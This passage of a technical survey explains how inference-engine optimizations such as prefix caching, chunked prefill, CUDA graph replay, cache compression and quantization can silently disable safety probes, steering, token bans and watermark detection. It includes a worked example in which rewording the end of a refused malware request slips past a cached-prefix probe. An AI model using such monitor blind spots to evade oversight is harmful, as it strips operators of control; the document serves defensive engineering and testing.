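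Detection with the Poisson method also depends less on the draft model. When Liu and colleagues changed only the draft model or its temperature, the share of watermarked texts detected moved by at most one percentage point with the Poisson method, compared with 6 to 11 points with keyed acceptance and 12 to 22 with the full-speed design. With the latter two methods, a routine change of draft model could weaken detection without visibly changing the quality of the text.

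### A choice for the operator

Neither paper overturned the theorem. He et al. avoided it by changing the definition of strength. Hu and Huang require the output to match the target model's own watermarked choice, but He et al.'s output does not, because it also depends on the draft model's probabilities. Hu and Huang had already acknowledged that a scheme might avoid the limit if strength were measured by a fixed detection score. Liu et al. changed the number of drafts, and they state that the theorem still applies when that number is fixed.

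An operator may have to give up only a little speed to keep a watermark at full strength. In Liu and colleagues' tests across two model pairs and two tasks, with four drafted tokens, the full-strength design produced 1 to 5% fewer tokens per pass than ordinary speculative decoding. The full-speed design lost 71 to 82% of the watermark evidence per token. A provider that needs a reliable watermark therefore has good reason to choose full strength over full speed, if the implementation is efficient.

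Better code can reduce the overhead, but it cannot remove the conflict Hu and Huang identified between watermark strength and decoding speed, so someone has to decide which to prioritize. Developers who leave the ordinary acceptance test in place are choosing speed, and the operator may not learn this until the detector starts to miss watermarked text.

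## Reused caches and interventions that miss the prompt

Prefix caching skips text that the engine has already processed, so a probe that runs during prefill can miss most of the prompt. The effects of steering can also stay in the stored keys and values and reach a later request that the operator never meant to steer.

### How the engine recognizes a repeated prompt

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes the matching. The engine divides the prompt into blocks and computes a hash for each one, a short fingerprint that practically never comes out the same for different data. For block $i$,

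$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\; t_i,\; e_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the block's tokens and $e_i$ is a list of extra values. Each hash includes the previous one, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. The engine stores only full blocks. With four-token blocks, a prompt that shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one can reuse only 8.

The extra values cover anything that changes the keys and values while the tokens stay the same. One is the identifier of a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that customizes the model. Another is the hash of an image, because every image appears in the prompt as the same placeholder tokens. A request can also include a "cache salt", an arbitrary string that is added to the first block's hash. Only requests with the same salt can share blocks, which stops one customer from using response times to work out what another has asked.

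vLLM's developers write that prefix caching "won't change model outputs". That holds as long as the hash covers everything that affects the stored keys and values. It also covers only outputs, not the activations that a probe reads.

Most of a prompt can come from the cache. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) examined a week of traffic from a service used mainly by AI agents, which resend their whole history at every step. Only 0.63 billion of the 10.5 billion tokens processed were unique, so a large enough cache could have supplied up to 94% of the total. *FAIRWAY* (Alikhani, Takbir and colleagues, 2026) replayed questions about financial documents, with prompts of about 1,500 tokens. For about half of the requests, the engine had to process only the question, a few tens of tokens.

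### A probe that reads only the new tokens

Suppose an operator uses the simple averaging probe on prompts, with a threshold of 1.5 on the score before the final squeeze. The engine uses four-token blocks, and a user sends two requests that differ only in one word at the end.

| Block | Content | Average score | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator's instructions | 0 | Computed | From cache |
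| 2 | Request for malware | 8 | Computed | From cache |
| 3 | Further details | 0 | Computed | From cache |
| 4 | "Answer in plain English" or "Answer in formal English" | 0 | Computed | Computed |

The first request scores $(0+8+0+0)/4 = 2$, and the operator's system refuses it, but the engine has already stored that request's blocks. When the second request arrives, the probe receives only block 4 and scores it 0, so the request goes through. The model can still attend to the whole prompt through the cached keys and values, so it can write the malware. The attacker doesn't need to know about caching, since rewording the end of a refused prompt is an obvious thing to try.

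The error can also cause a false alarm. If block 4 scored 4 and the others 0, the full average would be 1, too low to raise an alarm, but the probe would use only block 4's score and raise one anyway.

This attack is inferred from the mechanism, but developers have documented the missing activations. vLLM-Omni, a sister project of vLLM, serves models that work in stages, such as producing text and then turning it into speech. The later stage may need the earlier one's activations for the whole prompt. An issue on the project's tracker, vLLM's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O* (2026), gives an example with two text requests. For the second prompt, the engine returned activations for 57 positions without prefix caching but only 25 with it, a difference of two 16-position blocks.

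*Hidden states*, part of the manual for LMCache, a program that stores KV caches for reuse, warns that later stages can receive "truncated or wrong activations" when a cache is reused. This can affect probes too. If the first 32 positions are missing, the first row belongs to token 33, and code that looks up the user's text by position will read activations for the wrong tokens.

### Storing activations with the cache

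An operator can ensure that a probe sees the whole prompt by turning prefix caching off, but the server must then recompute shared prefixes. The operator can instead store the activations alongside the KV cache. LMCache can do this using the same keys, though the feature is off by default. The activations have their own memory pool, which may fill up first, so they may cover less of the prompt than the stored keys and values do. A probe should therefore compare the number of positions it received with the length of the prompt, and treat the check as not run if they differ.

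vLLM-Omni uses a similar remedy. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models*, the engine copies activations to system memory, in slots that mirror the KV cache. When a request reuses a block, the engine joins the stored activations to the newly computed ones and passes on the full set.

The main vLLM engine has had its own method for extracting activations since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the engine sends activations to a dummy draft model, which only saves them in its own KV cache. vLLM then manages them like any other cached data, so the method works with prefix caching. The activations take up a lot of space, with four layers for 8,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B taking 268 megabytes. The developers built the method for training draft models, and the first version writes the activations to disk, which is slow for a live safety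 check. The method also uses the engine's speculative-decoding setting, so an operator probably can't combine it with a real draft model.

An averaging probe needs only the sum of $w^{\top}x_j$ over the tokens in each block, so the engine could store that sum with the block and add up the stored sums when a request reuses the blocks. For a 16-token block of a model with 4,096 activations per token, the engine would store one number instead of 65,536. The cache key would have to include the probe's version, or the engine would combine scores from the old and new probes after retraining.

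### Reading only the last prompt token

The engine always computes the last token of the prompt, because it uses that token's activations to choose the first word of the answer. A probe that reads only this position therefore gets its input on every request, which Zhang and colleagues rely on in vLLM. The last token attends to the whole prompt through the cached keys and values, so its activations can reflect harmful text that the engine did not reprocess.

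*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for reading and changing activations in vLLM. Several of its example probes work this way, including one that estimates whether an agent is about to follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

The remedy ignores the evidence at every position except the last. In the malware example, the model's activations gave a clear signal while it read block 2. The last token's activations mainly help predict the next word and may carry only a faint trace of that signal. A probe at this position also can't show which passage triggered it. Developers have to train the probe and set its threshold for the last token, because one fitted to averages may not work there.

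Some monitors that appear to need only the last token also depend on earlier ones. Ko and colleagues include one that measures the model's attention to the operator's instructions, since low attention can indicate an attack. The monitor computes this from the last token's query and the keys of earlier tokens. The instructions usually come at the start of the prompt, the part most likely to be cached. Code that captures keys during the forward pass would miss cached keys, so an operator should check that the monitor gets them from the KV cache.

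### Steering left in the cache

When an engine steers a model during prefill, later layers compute their keys and values from the changed activations, and the engine caches the results. vLLM's examples of extra values for the block hash do not include steering settings. If the settings are not in the hash, the steered and unsteered versions of a block have the same hash, and the engine treats them as identical.

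Suppose an operator steers its model towards refusal on requests from the public but not on those from its own security team. All requests start with the same 48 tokens of instructions, which fill three 16-token blocks.

1. A public request arrives first. The engine processes the instructions with steering and stores the three blocks.
2. A security analyst's request arrives. Its hashes match, so the engine reuses the steered blocks, and the model may refuse work that the operator wanted to allow.

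If the analyst's request comes first, the public request inherits unsteered instructions and gets weaker protection than the operator measured in tests.

A simplified calculation shows the possible size of the effect. In attention, each new token takes a weighted average of the value vectors, with weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. If steering shifts every value vector it touches by the same amount $u$, the average shifts by

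$$u \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{steered}} a_j.$$

Let the new token give 70% of its attention to the instructions and 30% to the rest of the text.

| Request | Instructions in the cache | Shift received through attention |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Steered | 100% |
| Steered | Unsteered | 30% |
| Unsteered | Steered | 70% |
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 0% |

In the mixed cases, the unsteered request receives more of the shift by this route than the steered one does. The steered request also has the vector added directly to its new tokens, so 30% is an underestimate of its total steering.

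*What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) provides some evidence that attention values matter. The study examined refusal and blocked steering's influence on one part of attention at a time. Steering's influence on the attention weights mattered little. The steering vector influenced the values largely by adding to them directly, as in the formula. The experiment did not reuse caches between requests, so the contamination is still inferred from the mechanism.

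The conditions for this contamination exist in current software. Ko and colleagues' plug-in lets each request override the steering vector, its strength and the layers it acts on, so one engine can run requests with identical prompts but different steering. An operator can check for contamination by sending a steered request, then an unsteered one with the same prompt, and comparing the second answer with one produced from an empty cache.

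Contamination can also occur within one conversation. vLLM caches blocks filled during decode as well as prompt blocks. The next turn includes the previous answer in its prompt, so it can reuse blocks computed with steering even if the operator has since turned steering off or changed the vector. In the agent traffic that Liu, Yu and Yang studied, the median system-prompt block stayed in use for about five minutes, but one in a hundred stayed in use for 3.6 days or more. An old vector could therefore affect answers for days unless the operator clears the cache.

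The natural fix is to treat steering like an adapter and include its settings in the hash. In vLLM, an operator could probably do this by using a different cache salt for each combination of vector, strength and layers, although the documentation presents salts only as a privacy feature. The operator's server has to assign the salt, because users who chose their own could join another group's cache. If salts already separate customers, each salt has to encode both the customer and the steering settings. The engine then computes and stores the shared instructions once for every salt.

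### Prompts split into chunks

Engines also split long prompts across several forward passes, a technique called chunked prefill. Alikhani and colleagues give vLLM 0.16's limits as 2,048 prompt tokens per pass on smaller GPUs and 8,192 on Nvidia's H100 class. At the higher limit, a 10,000-token prompt takes two passes, of 8,192 and 1,808 tokens. A probe that computes a fresh average in each pass and keeps the latest one would score only the last 18% of the prompt. Code that reads the "last token" after the first pass would get token 8,192 instead of token 10,000. The probe has to carry its sum and token count from pass to pass and wait until the whole prompt has been processed before it produces a score.

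Chunking slightly changes the computed numbers even when the code is correct, because it alters the GPU computation much as a different kernel would. The way a prompt is split can also vary with load, since the engine serves running requests first and gives new prompts what remains of the limit. Zhang and colleagues found that turning on vLLM's default optimizations, including chunked prefill and prefix caching, changed the rates of harmful answers and false refusals by at most 0.7 percentage points. They changed several settings together, so the result does not isolate the effect of chunking, but it gives no sign of a large one.

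### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Some operators run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, so that each group suits its workload. The prefill machine processes the prompt, produces the first token of the answer and sends the KV cache to a decode machine. If an operator installs steering only on the decode machines, the prompt's keys and values are computed without it. If a probe runs on the prompt, its result must be sent along with the request, or the decode machine will generate the rest of the answer without it.

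*Logits Processing* documents a gap of this kind in Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running serving engines across many machines. Dynamo activates logits processors only on machines that handle decode or both prefill and decode, so a separate prefill machine chooses the first token without them. NVIDIA describes the problem for a built-in test processor that forces the model to write "Hello world!", and advises developers to run that test with both phases together. Dynamo does not yet load developers' own processors in normal use. The planned loader will use the same shared code, so it will have the same gap unless NVIDIA changes that code.

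The first token matters more than most because refusals begin there. Suppose an operator bans "Sure" as an opening word, and the model would otherwise use it 20% of the time. On a single machine the ban always works. If prefill and decode run on separate machines and only the decode machine applies the ban, 20% of answers still open with "Sure", because the prefill machine has already chosen the first token. A ban on the phrase "Project Falcon" can fail for a similar reason. If the first token is "Project", a processor that starts on the decode machine must include that token in its history, or it will let "Falcon" through.

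### Compressed caches and lost instructions

Evicting blocks from a prefix cache does not make a model lose its instructions while it is answering. vLLM evicts only blocks that no running request is using, and it recomputes evicted blocks if a later request needs them. Cache compression carries more risk because it shrinks the cache of a request that is still running. Some methods store the keys and values with fewer bits, and others discard the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant.

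Discarding cached tokens can remove a safety rule that rarely applies. Suppose the system prompt says never to mention Project Falcon, and a user spends fifty turns asking about invoices. The model barely attends to the rule during those turns, so a method that keeps the most-attended tokens would discard it. When the user then asks for the code name, the model can no longer attend to the rule, even though it is still in the operator's log of the prompt.

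The loss produces no error, because attention adjusts to whatever tokens remain. If $K$ is the set of tokens kept, the weight on each of them becomes

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{k \in K} a_k}.$$

If the discarded rule would have received 40% of the attention, every other weight rises by two thirds so that the weights still add up to 1. The model still writes fluently, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the loss.

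A suitable test would run the same long conversations with a full cache and with caches compressed to several levels, and count violations of each rule separately. It should include rules that become relevant only late in the conversation. Operators can also exempt the system prompt from compression, which takes little extra memory when the conversation is much longer than the prompt. They should not share a compressed cache under an ordinary token hash, because tokens that were unimportant in one user's conversation may matter to another user's request.

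### Steering through the cache itself

Some researchers steer the model by editing the cache deliberately. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, proceed as follows:

1. They write pairs of prompts, one with the desired behaviour and one without it.
2. At the last token of each prompt, they record the keys and values in every layer. The average differences between the two kinds of prompt become the steering vectors $S_l^k$ and $S_l^v$ for layer $l$.
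3. When a new request arrives, the model processes the prompt normally.
4. They then edit the stored key and value of one token near the end of the prompt, once in each layer:

$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v,$$

where $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength. The model generates the answer from the edited cache with no further intervention. Ordinary steering usually repeats its change at every output token, so this method adds almost no cost during decode.

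Belitsky and colleagues used cache steering to make small models reason step by step, with mixed results. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions, while ordinary steering left it at 74.2%. On GSM8K, the same model fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. They did not test safety, so an operator who wanted to strengthen refusals this way would need new experiments.

The method can also affect other requests when the engine shares caches. With a 40-token prompt and 16-token blocks, the edited token lies in the third block, which is half full and belongs only to this request. After eight output tokens the block is full, and vLLM stores it under a hash that covers its tokens but not the edit. The next turn of the conversation then reuses the edited block, even if the operator no longer wants the steering. With a 48-token prompt, the third block is already full and shareable when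 the edit happens, so the edit could change an answer the model is already writing for another user.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the attention keys of the instructions by a factor of at least 1 to make the model follow them more closely. If those instructions are a system prompt, their cache blocks are among the most widely shared. Code that edited a shared block directly could apply the factor again for each new request, so a factor of 1.5 would become 2.25 after the second request. To prevent this, the code has to copy the block before editing it and store the copy under a separate cache key.

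Cache steering can also stop working partway through an answer. Belitsky and colleagues' method depends entirely on one token's keys and values. If a compression method discards them, or if the engine frees the request's memory and later rebuilds the cache from the tokens, the model continues unsteered and the engine reports no error.

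## Compiled graphs that skip safety code

When a serving engine replays a CUDA graph, it skips safety code that wasn't recorded in the graph. The code still appears to be in place, and the engine reports no error.

### How the engine makes the recording

Developers write a model as nested Python modules, one for each layer with smaller ones inside it. Each module has a "forward" function that launches GPU operations. An engine such as vLLM turns these functions into a recording in four steps:

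1. It loads the weights and sets aside fixed areas of GPU memory, called buffers, for the model's inputs and outputs.
2. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, traces the forward functions and generates faster GPU code from them. vLLM's developers call the compiler a core component of the engine.
3. The engine runs the compiled code on dummy inputs while CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, records each operation. It makes separate recordings for several batch sizes, because the sizes in a recording cannot change.
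4. To serve a real step, the engine copies the new tokens into the input buffer and replays the whole recording with one call.

vLLM finishes all compilation before it serves the first request. A probe that an operator attaches to a running server therefore comes too late for both the compiler and the recording.

According to *Constraints*, NVIDIA's guide to the limits of CUDA graphs, a recording contains GPU operations, their arguments and the exact memory addresses they use. By default, only the values stored at those addresses can change between replays. The Python code around the operations runs once, during recording.

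### A probe that observes nothing

Researchers usually attach probes with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a module's forward function runs. Hooks are popular because they require no change to the model's code. In the following pseudocode, an operator adds one to layer 24 after the engine has started:

```
latest_score = 0.0

function probe_hook(activations):
    latest_score = dot(w, activations)

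recording = record(model, input_buffer)    # engine start-up
model.layer[24].add_hook(probe_hook)       # succeeds

for each step:
    copy new tokens into input_buffer
    replay(recording)                      # never calls layer 24's forward function
    if latest_score > threshold:           # latest_score is still 0.0
        refuse
```

The probe still appears in the list of hooks on layer 24, but the replay bypasses the forward function, so PyTorch never calls the hook. The code then compares the initial value, 0.0, with the threshold at every step. If the initial value were None, Python would at least raise an error at the first comparison.

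NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* demonstrates the fault with a small model of three layers inside a container module. The example records the model with a standard PyTorch function, adds a hook to each of the four modules and runs the model once. Only the container's hook runs, so a developer who tested only the outermost module would wrongly conclude that hooks work.

Installing the hook before recording helps only in part, because the recording keeps some pieces of the hook and loses others.

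| Part of the hook | During recording | On each replay |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a steering vector on the GPU | Runs and enters the recording | Runs, using the vector at the recorded address |
| Steering strength stored as a Python number | Enters the recording as a constant | Keeps its start-up value |
| A Python test such as "if steering is on" | Determines which operations enter the recording | Does not run, so the choice never changes |
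| Saving a score in a Python variable | Runs on the dummy input | Does not run, so the old score remains |
| Copying a score to the CPU and waiting for it | Stops the recording with an error | Not applicable |

The error in the last row is the easiest outcome to deal with. NVIDIA's *Capture Failures* notes that an explicit error is easier to debug than a recording that succeeds and gives wrong results.

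The frozen values matter most for steering. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a program records the calculation 2³ and replays it with the exponent changed to 4 and then 5, but each replay returns 8. Likewise, if the steering strength is zero at start-up and the operator later raises it to 4, the model continues unsteered. Replacing the steering vector can fail too, because Python may store the new vector at a new address while the recording still reads from the old address. If PyTorch has since reused that memory, the engine adds unrelated numbers to the activations.

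Saved outputs can also be wrong, because each replay writes its results to the same place. Code that saves references to the results instead of copies ends up with a list of identical entries. For example, if a probe scores four tokens 8, 0, 0 and 0, the average should be 2. If its code saved only references, all four entries would be 0 after the last step, and the average would be 0.

Constable (2023) explains in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* that torch.compile includes hooks installed before compilation but by default does not detect later changes to them. PyTorch can check for changes at every run, but these checks are off because they take time.

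### Hooks that run on some steps only

A hook can also run for only part of a request. vLLM can replay one recording of the full forward pass, replay it in pieces, or use no recording, and it chooses among the available modes based on what is in the batch. If the attention software doesn't support the operator's chosen mode, vLLM switches to the closest supported one. In a setup that uses recordings only for decode, a hook might run on the prompt and stop once the answer begins. A tester who sees one score per request in the log could easily miss this.

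Engine upgrades can change which steps use recordings. In SGLang, recordings now cover prefill as well as decode. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that the default for prefill is now a "breakable" graph, which replays the forward pass in segments. It reports that this method needs about a quarter of the code of the earlier compiler-based method and builds the recordings 3.8 to 5.2 times faster. But after an upgrade, a prompt probe that relied on ordinary Python execution during prefill could stop working even though its code hadn't changed.

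### Verdicts that come late

In a simple engine, the GPU finishes a step and then waits while the CPU, also called the host, reads the results and prepares the next step. Asynchronous scheduling removes this pause by starting the next step before the host has processed the previous step's results. If a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and the host's work takes 5, the time per token falls from 25 milliseconds to 20.

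If the host evaluates a probe's score, the result then arrives late. For example, if step 10 produces a score above the threshold, the GPU is already working on step 11 by the time the host reads it. If the host needs 50 milliseconds to evaluate the score, steps 11, 12 and 13 will all have started by the time it finishes.

The harm from a late verdict depends on what the verdict controls. If it triggers a refusal, the delay wastes a few steps of computation, provided that the engine withholds the text until the verdict arrives. If it should turn on steering or a token ban, the delay is more harmful because the model has already chosen the next token without that intervention. Speculative decoding can increase the number of tokens generated during the delay. With five drafted tokens per pass, a three-step delay can produce up to 18 tokens.

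The host's token count also falls behind, so a policy that relies on it to evaluate an answer at token 64 can read the activations of a different token. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues count each request's forward passes.

The host can also overwrite an input before the GPU has read it. NVIDIA shows this with a program that squares 0, 1, 2 and 3 in successive steps. The host doesn't wait between steps, so the GPU reads 3 every time and returns 9 for all four. If the numbers marked which requests to steer, the engine would apply a later step's choices to the current batch. To prevent this, the host can wait for the GPU before changing the value, or copy each value into GPU memory through the same queue as the replay, which keeps the operations in order.

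### Putting the measure inside the recording

Eager mode makes ordinary hooks work because Python runs at every step. In vLLM, `--enforce-eager` turns off both torch.compile and CUDA graphs. A separate setting turns off only CUDA graphs, but the compiler could still ignore a hook that the operator added too late.

Developers can also put a CPU function into the recording, and CUDA then runs that function on every replay. NVIDIA notes that the function cannot make CUDA calls, so it can write a log entry but cannot launch a probe's calculation on the GPU.

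The faster solution is to write the measure as GPU operations that use fixed memory addresses and install it before recording. Version 1 of IBM's vLLM Hook plug-in does this by default. It gives each layer a permanent buffer, and the recorded operations copy activations into it. Python code outside the recording matches each row to its request and collects the results. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown during decode as small. The plug-in also supports ordinary PyTorch hooks, but only in eager mode, so operators need to know which method their code uses.

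Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, solved a similar problem for personalization. They customize a model with small adapters that act on the prompt and stay off during the answer. One type changes a layer's activation vector $h$ by adding a learned correction:

$$h' = h + m\,B^{\top}(Ah + b),$$

where $A$, $B$ and $b$ are the adapter's weights, and $m$ is 1 for prompt tokens and 0 for output tokens. An ordinary program would use a Python test to decide whether to add the correction, but a recording would freeze that choice. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues instead compute the values of $m$ in Python before the forward pass and write them into a fixed buffer. The recorded operation reads the buffer on each replay, and multiplying by zero turns the correction off.

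The same method would work for steering, with a steering vector multiplied by a strength in place of the correction. If a batch contains one request to steer and one to leave alone, the buffer holds 1 for the first request's tokens and 0 for the second's. Two recordings, one with steering and one without, would not be enough here because the two requests share a forward pass.

The adapter weights also stay at fixed addresses, so Lanpouthakoun and colleagues can overwrite them while the engine is running. The next replay uses the new weights without recording the graph again. An operator could update a steering vector in the same way. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues have not tested their software with speculative decoding, and Zhang and colleagues' system does not support it.

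vLLM's built-in method for extracting activations is a poor fit for a probe that scores answers, because it saves only prompt tokens, as Schmitt-Ulms notes. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* describes a tool called DMI that covers both prefill and decode. On Qwen3-4B, it captured about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's method. A probe that reads one layer needs only a small part of that.

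### Detecting a missing capture

A fixed buffer can hide a failure. If the engine replays a recording that lacks the capture operation, the buffer still holds activations from an earlier step, and the probe scores those. The score looks normal but may be for another user's text.

Zhang and colleagues detect this with a step number:

```
function layer_24_forward(x):              # installed before recording
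    gpu_copy(x, activation_buffer)
    gpu_copy(current_step, seen_step)
    return original_forward(x)

for each step t:
    current_step = t                       # stored at a fixed GPU address
    replay(recording)
    on the GPU:
        if seen_step != t: mark the check as failed
        else: score activation_buffer
```

If the capture is missing at step 812, `seen_step` still contains an older number and the comparison fails. In tests, Zhang and colleagues removed the capture for 384 requests and deleted a single observation for another 32, and the system refused all 416. A matching step number shows that the copy ran, but not that it copied from the right layer, so they also check the location and size of each capture at start-up.

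They run the comparison and the probe on the GPU, before the model computes its logits. If the result is to stop, the GPU forces the end-of-text token in the same step. The host processes its records after the next pass has begun, so only the log entry is delayed.

### Old compiled code

Compilation takes time, so vLLM saves the compiled code and, by default, reuses it when the server restarts. It identifies saved code by a hash, as it does with cached prompts. The hash covers vLLM's settings, PyTorch's settings, the model's forward function and the functions that the forward function calls.

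A plug-in can cause a mismatch if its settings are not in the hash. An operator might run the server without a probe, then install one and restart. If the hash has not changed, vLLM loads the old compiled code, which has no capture operation. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by adding their capture settings to the hash.

vLLM's developers have dealt with a similar risk in their own settings. vLLM's *[torch.compile] config hashing refactor follow-ups* (2026), an entry on the project's issue tracker, describes a move towards including new settings in the hash unless a developer excludes them, so that nobody leaves one out by accident. This protects vLLM's own settings, but a plug-in that keeps its settings elsewhere still has to add them. An operator who suspects a mismatch can turn off the cache and see whether the probe starts working.

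The hash should cover anything that changes the compiled operations, such as which layers the probe reads. Unlike the prefix cache's hash, it doesn't need to include the values of a steering vector in a fixed buffer, because the same compiled code works with any values in that buffer.

### What each approach costs

Zhang and colleagues measured throughput on an H100 GPU, with each request producing exactly 256 tokens. Besides probes, they tested a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), two published interpretability tools that rewrite activations as a combination of many features. These features often correspond to recognizable concepts. The safety rules used 15 of the transcoder's 163,840 features and 15 of the SAE's 262,144.

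| Setup | Share of vLLM's normal throughput | GPUs needed to match 100 normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| Capture inside the recording, evaluation on the GPU | At least 96.4% | At most 104 |
| No safety measure, but with the settings that host evaluation requires | 81 to 85% | 118 to 123 |
| Probe attached by a Python hook, in eager mode | 35 to 49% | 204 to 286 |
| Transcoder features evaluated on the host, batch of 128 | 22% | 455 |
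| SAE features evaluated on the host, batch of 128 | 17% | 588 |

The GPU counts are calculated from the throughput figures, assuming the number of GPUs scales with throughput. The SAE ran on Gemma-3-4B and the other setups ran on Qwen3-4B, but the 96.4% minimum covers both models.

Host evaluation requires turning off asynchronous scheduling, prefix caching and two other optimizations, which accounts for the loss in the second row. The losses in the last two rows are much larger because the host reads each feature separately and the GPU has to wait for each read. Copying all 15 values together would probably reduce the loss, so these two figures partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues wrote the code.

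The eager-mode figures may also overstate the slowdown for large models. Python takes roughly the same time to launch a layer's operations regardless of the layer's width, while the GPU takes longer to run them in a bigger model. Capture inside the recording slowed larger models proportionally less, retaining 98.6 to 99.4% of normal throughput on Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the Python hook on those models.

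### Why operators may skip the recheck

Capturing the safety code inside the recorded graph adds the least overhead at run time but is the hardest approach to build. It requires GPU code, fixed buffers and knowledge of the engine's internals, whereas a researcher can write a Python hook in a few lines. A safety team is therefore likely to begin with a hook in eager mode, where its tests will pass.

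If the finished service then needs two to three times as many GPUs, its operator has a strong reason to drop the probe. Turning compilation back on is even more tempting, because it takes one changed setting, doubles or triples throughput, and seems to keep the probe, since the hook is still in the code. Unless somebody repeats the safety tests in compiled mode, the operator's usual metrics will all make the change look successful.

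The defaults in this software also favour speed. Constable presents PyTorch's failure to notice changed hooks as a deliberate trade-off for faster execution. Schmitt-Ulms writes that vLLM's extraction feature had to add no overhead for the many deployments that don't use it. Both choices are reasonable for most users, but they leave a probe's operator to check whether it still runs. Zhang and colleagues' software guards against the unsafe change by refusing to start when the compiled model lacks the capture. A team that uses an ordinary hook could add a simpler start-up check that stops the server unless eager mode is on.

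## Quantization, refusals and detectors

Quantization can interfere with safety measures even when they run at the right time and on the right request, because it slightly changes the model's weights. This can change how often the model refuses, since trained refusal depends on those weights, and can shift the activations that probes read and steering vectors modify. Developers usually fit probes and steering vectors at full precision (16 bits per weight), so both may work less well on the quantized model. Researchers have studied the effect on refusals extensively, with conflicting results. The few tests of probes and steering vectors across precisions are fairly reassuring.

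### How rounding changes the weights

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight $w$ in a group with

$$\hat w = s\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\,-2^{b-1},\,2^{b-1}-1\big),\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) gives this version, where $b$ is the number of bits and $s$ is the step between neighbouring values. The clip function keeps the integers within the available range, which is −8 to 7 for 4 bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the step is $0.70/7 = 0.1$.

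| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Nearest integer | New weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

With 8 bits the step would be about 0.0055, and no rounding error would exceed 0.003. A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 2.8, the 4-bit step would be 0.4, and both −0.12 and 0.04 would become zero. Engineers limit this effect by giving each small group of weights, often 32 or 64 of them, its own step.

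INT8 and INT4 mean 8-bit and 4-bit integers. GPTQ and AWQ are popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. NF4 spaces its 16 values unevenly to suit the usual distribution of weights. Q4_K_M is a roughly 4-bit file format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. These methods usually round only the weights, whereas W4A4 rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits.

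### Why a small average error can change refusals

Many methods choose the rounding that changes a layer's output least on sample text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write this reconstruction error as

$$E = \lVert WX - Q(W)\,Q(X)\rVert^2,$$

where $W$ holds the layer's weights, $X$ holds its input activations and $Q$ is the rounding. The sample is usually general text, such as 128 passages from Wikipedia, so harmful requests have little or no influence on the result.

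Suppose harmful requests make up 0.1% of the sample and have an average error of 1.0, while the rest has an average error of 0.01. Eliminating the error on harmful requests would lower the overall average by 0.001. Cutting the error on the rest by a fifth would lower it by 0.002, so minimizing the average favors the second change. The average also treats an error that makes the model more compliant the same as an equally large one that makes it more cautious.

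As with batching, a small quantization error can reverse a close decision, such as whether the answer to a borderline request begins with "I" or "Sure". A quality test can miss this because the same error doesn't change the output where the best token is far more likely than the others. Quantization errors stay in the weights and affect every user who sends that request, whereas batching differences vary with the load.

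### Good quality scores with fewer refusals

Operators commonly check a quantized model's quality first and examine its safety only if the quality looks suspicious. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 model-format combinations, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points while refusals of harmful AdvBench requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table gives five of these nine, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference text.

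| Model and format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K (the lowest-precision llama.cpp format tested) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models. As judged by a language model, no Q4_K_M file changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, while AWQ changed it by up to 57 points. The number of bits is therefore a poor predictor of how much quantization changes refusals. A second language model relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All nine cases remained after the relabelling, but no human checked the labels.

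Kadadekar also found a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. Models that had lost refusals began their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score built from four such features flagged all nine cases and a tenth that narrowly missed the quality limit, while rating 23 of the 45 quantized models as low risk. The score's weights and cut-offs come from the same 45 models, so an operator would have to recalibrate it before using it elsewhere.

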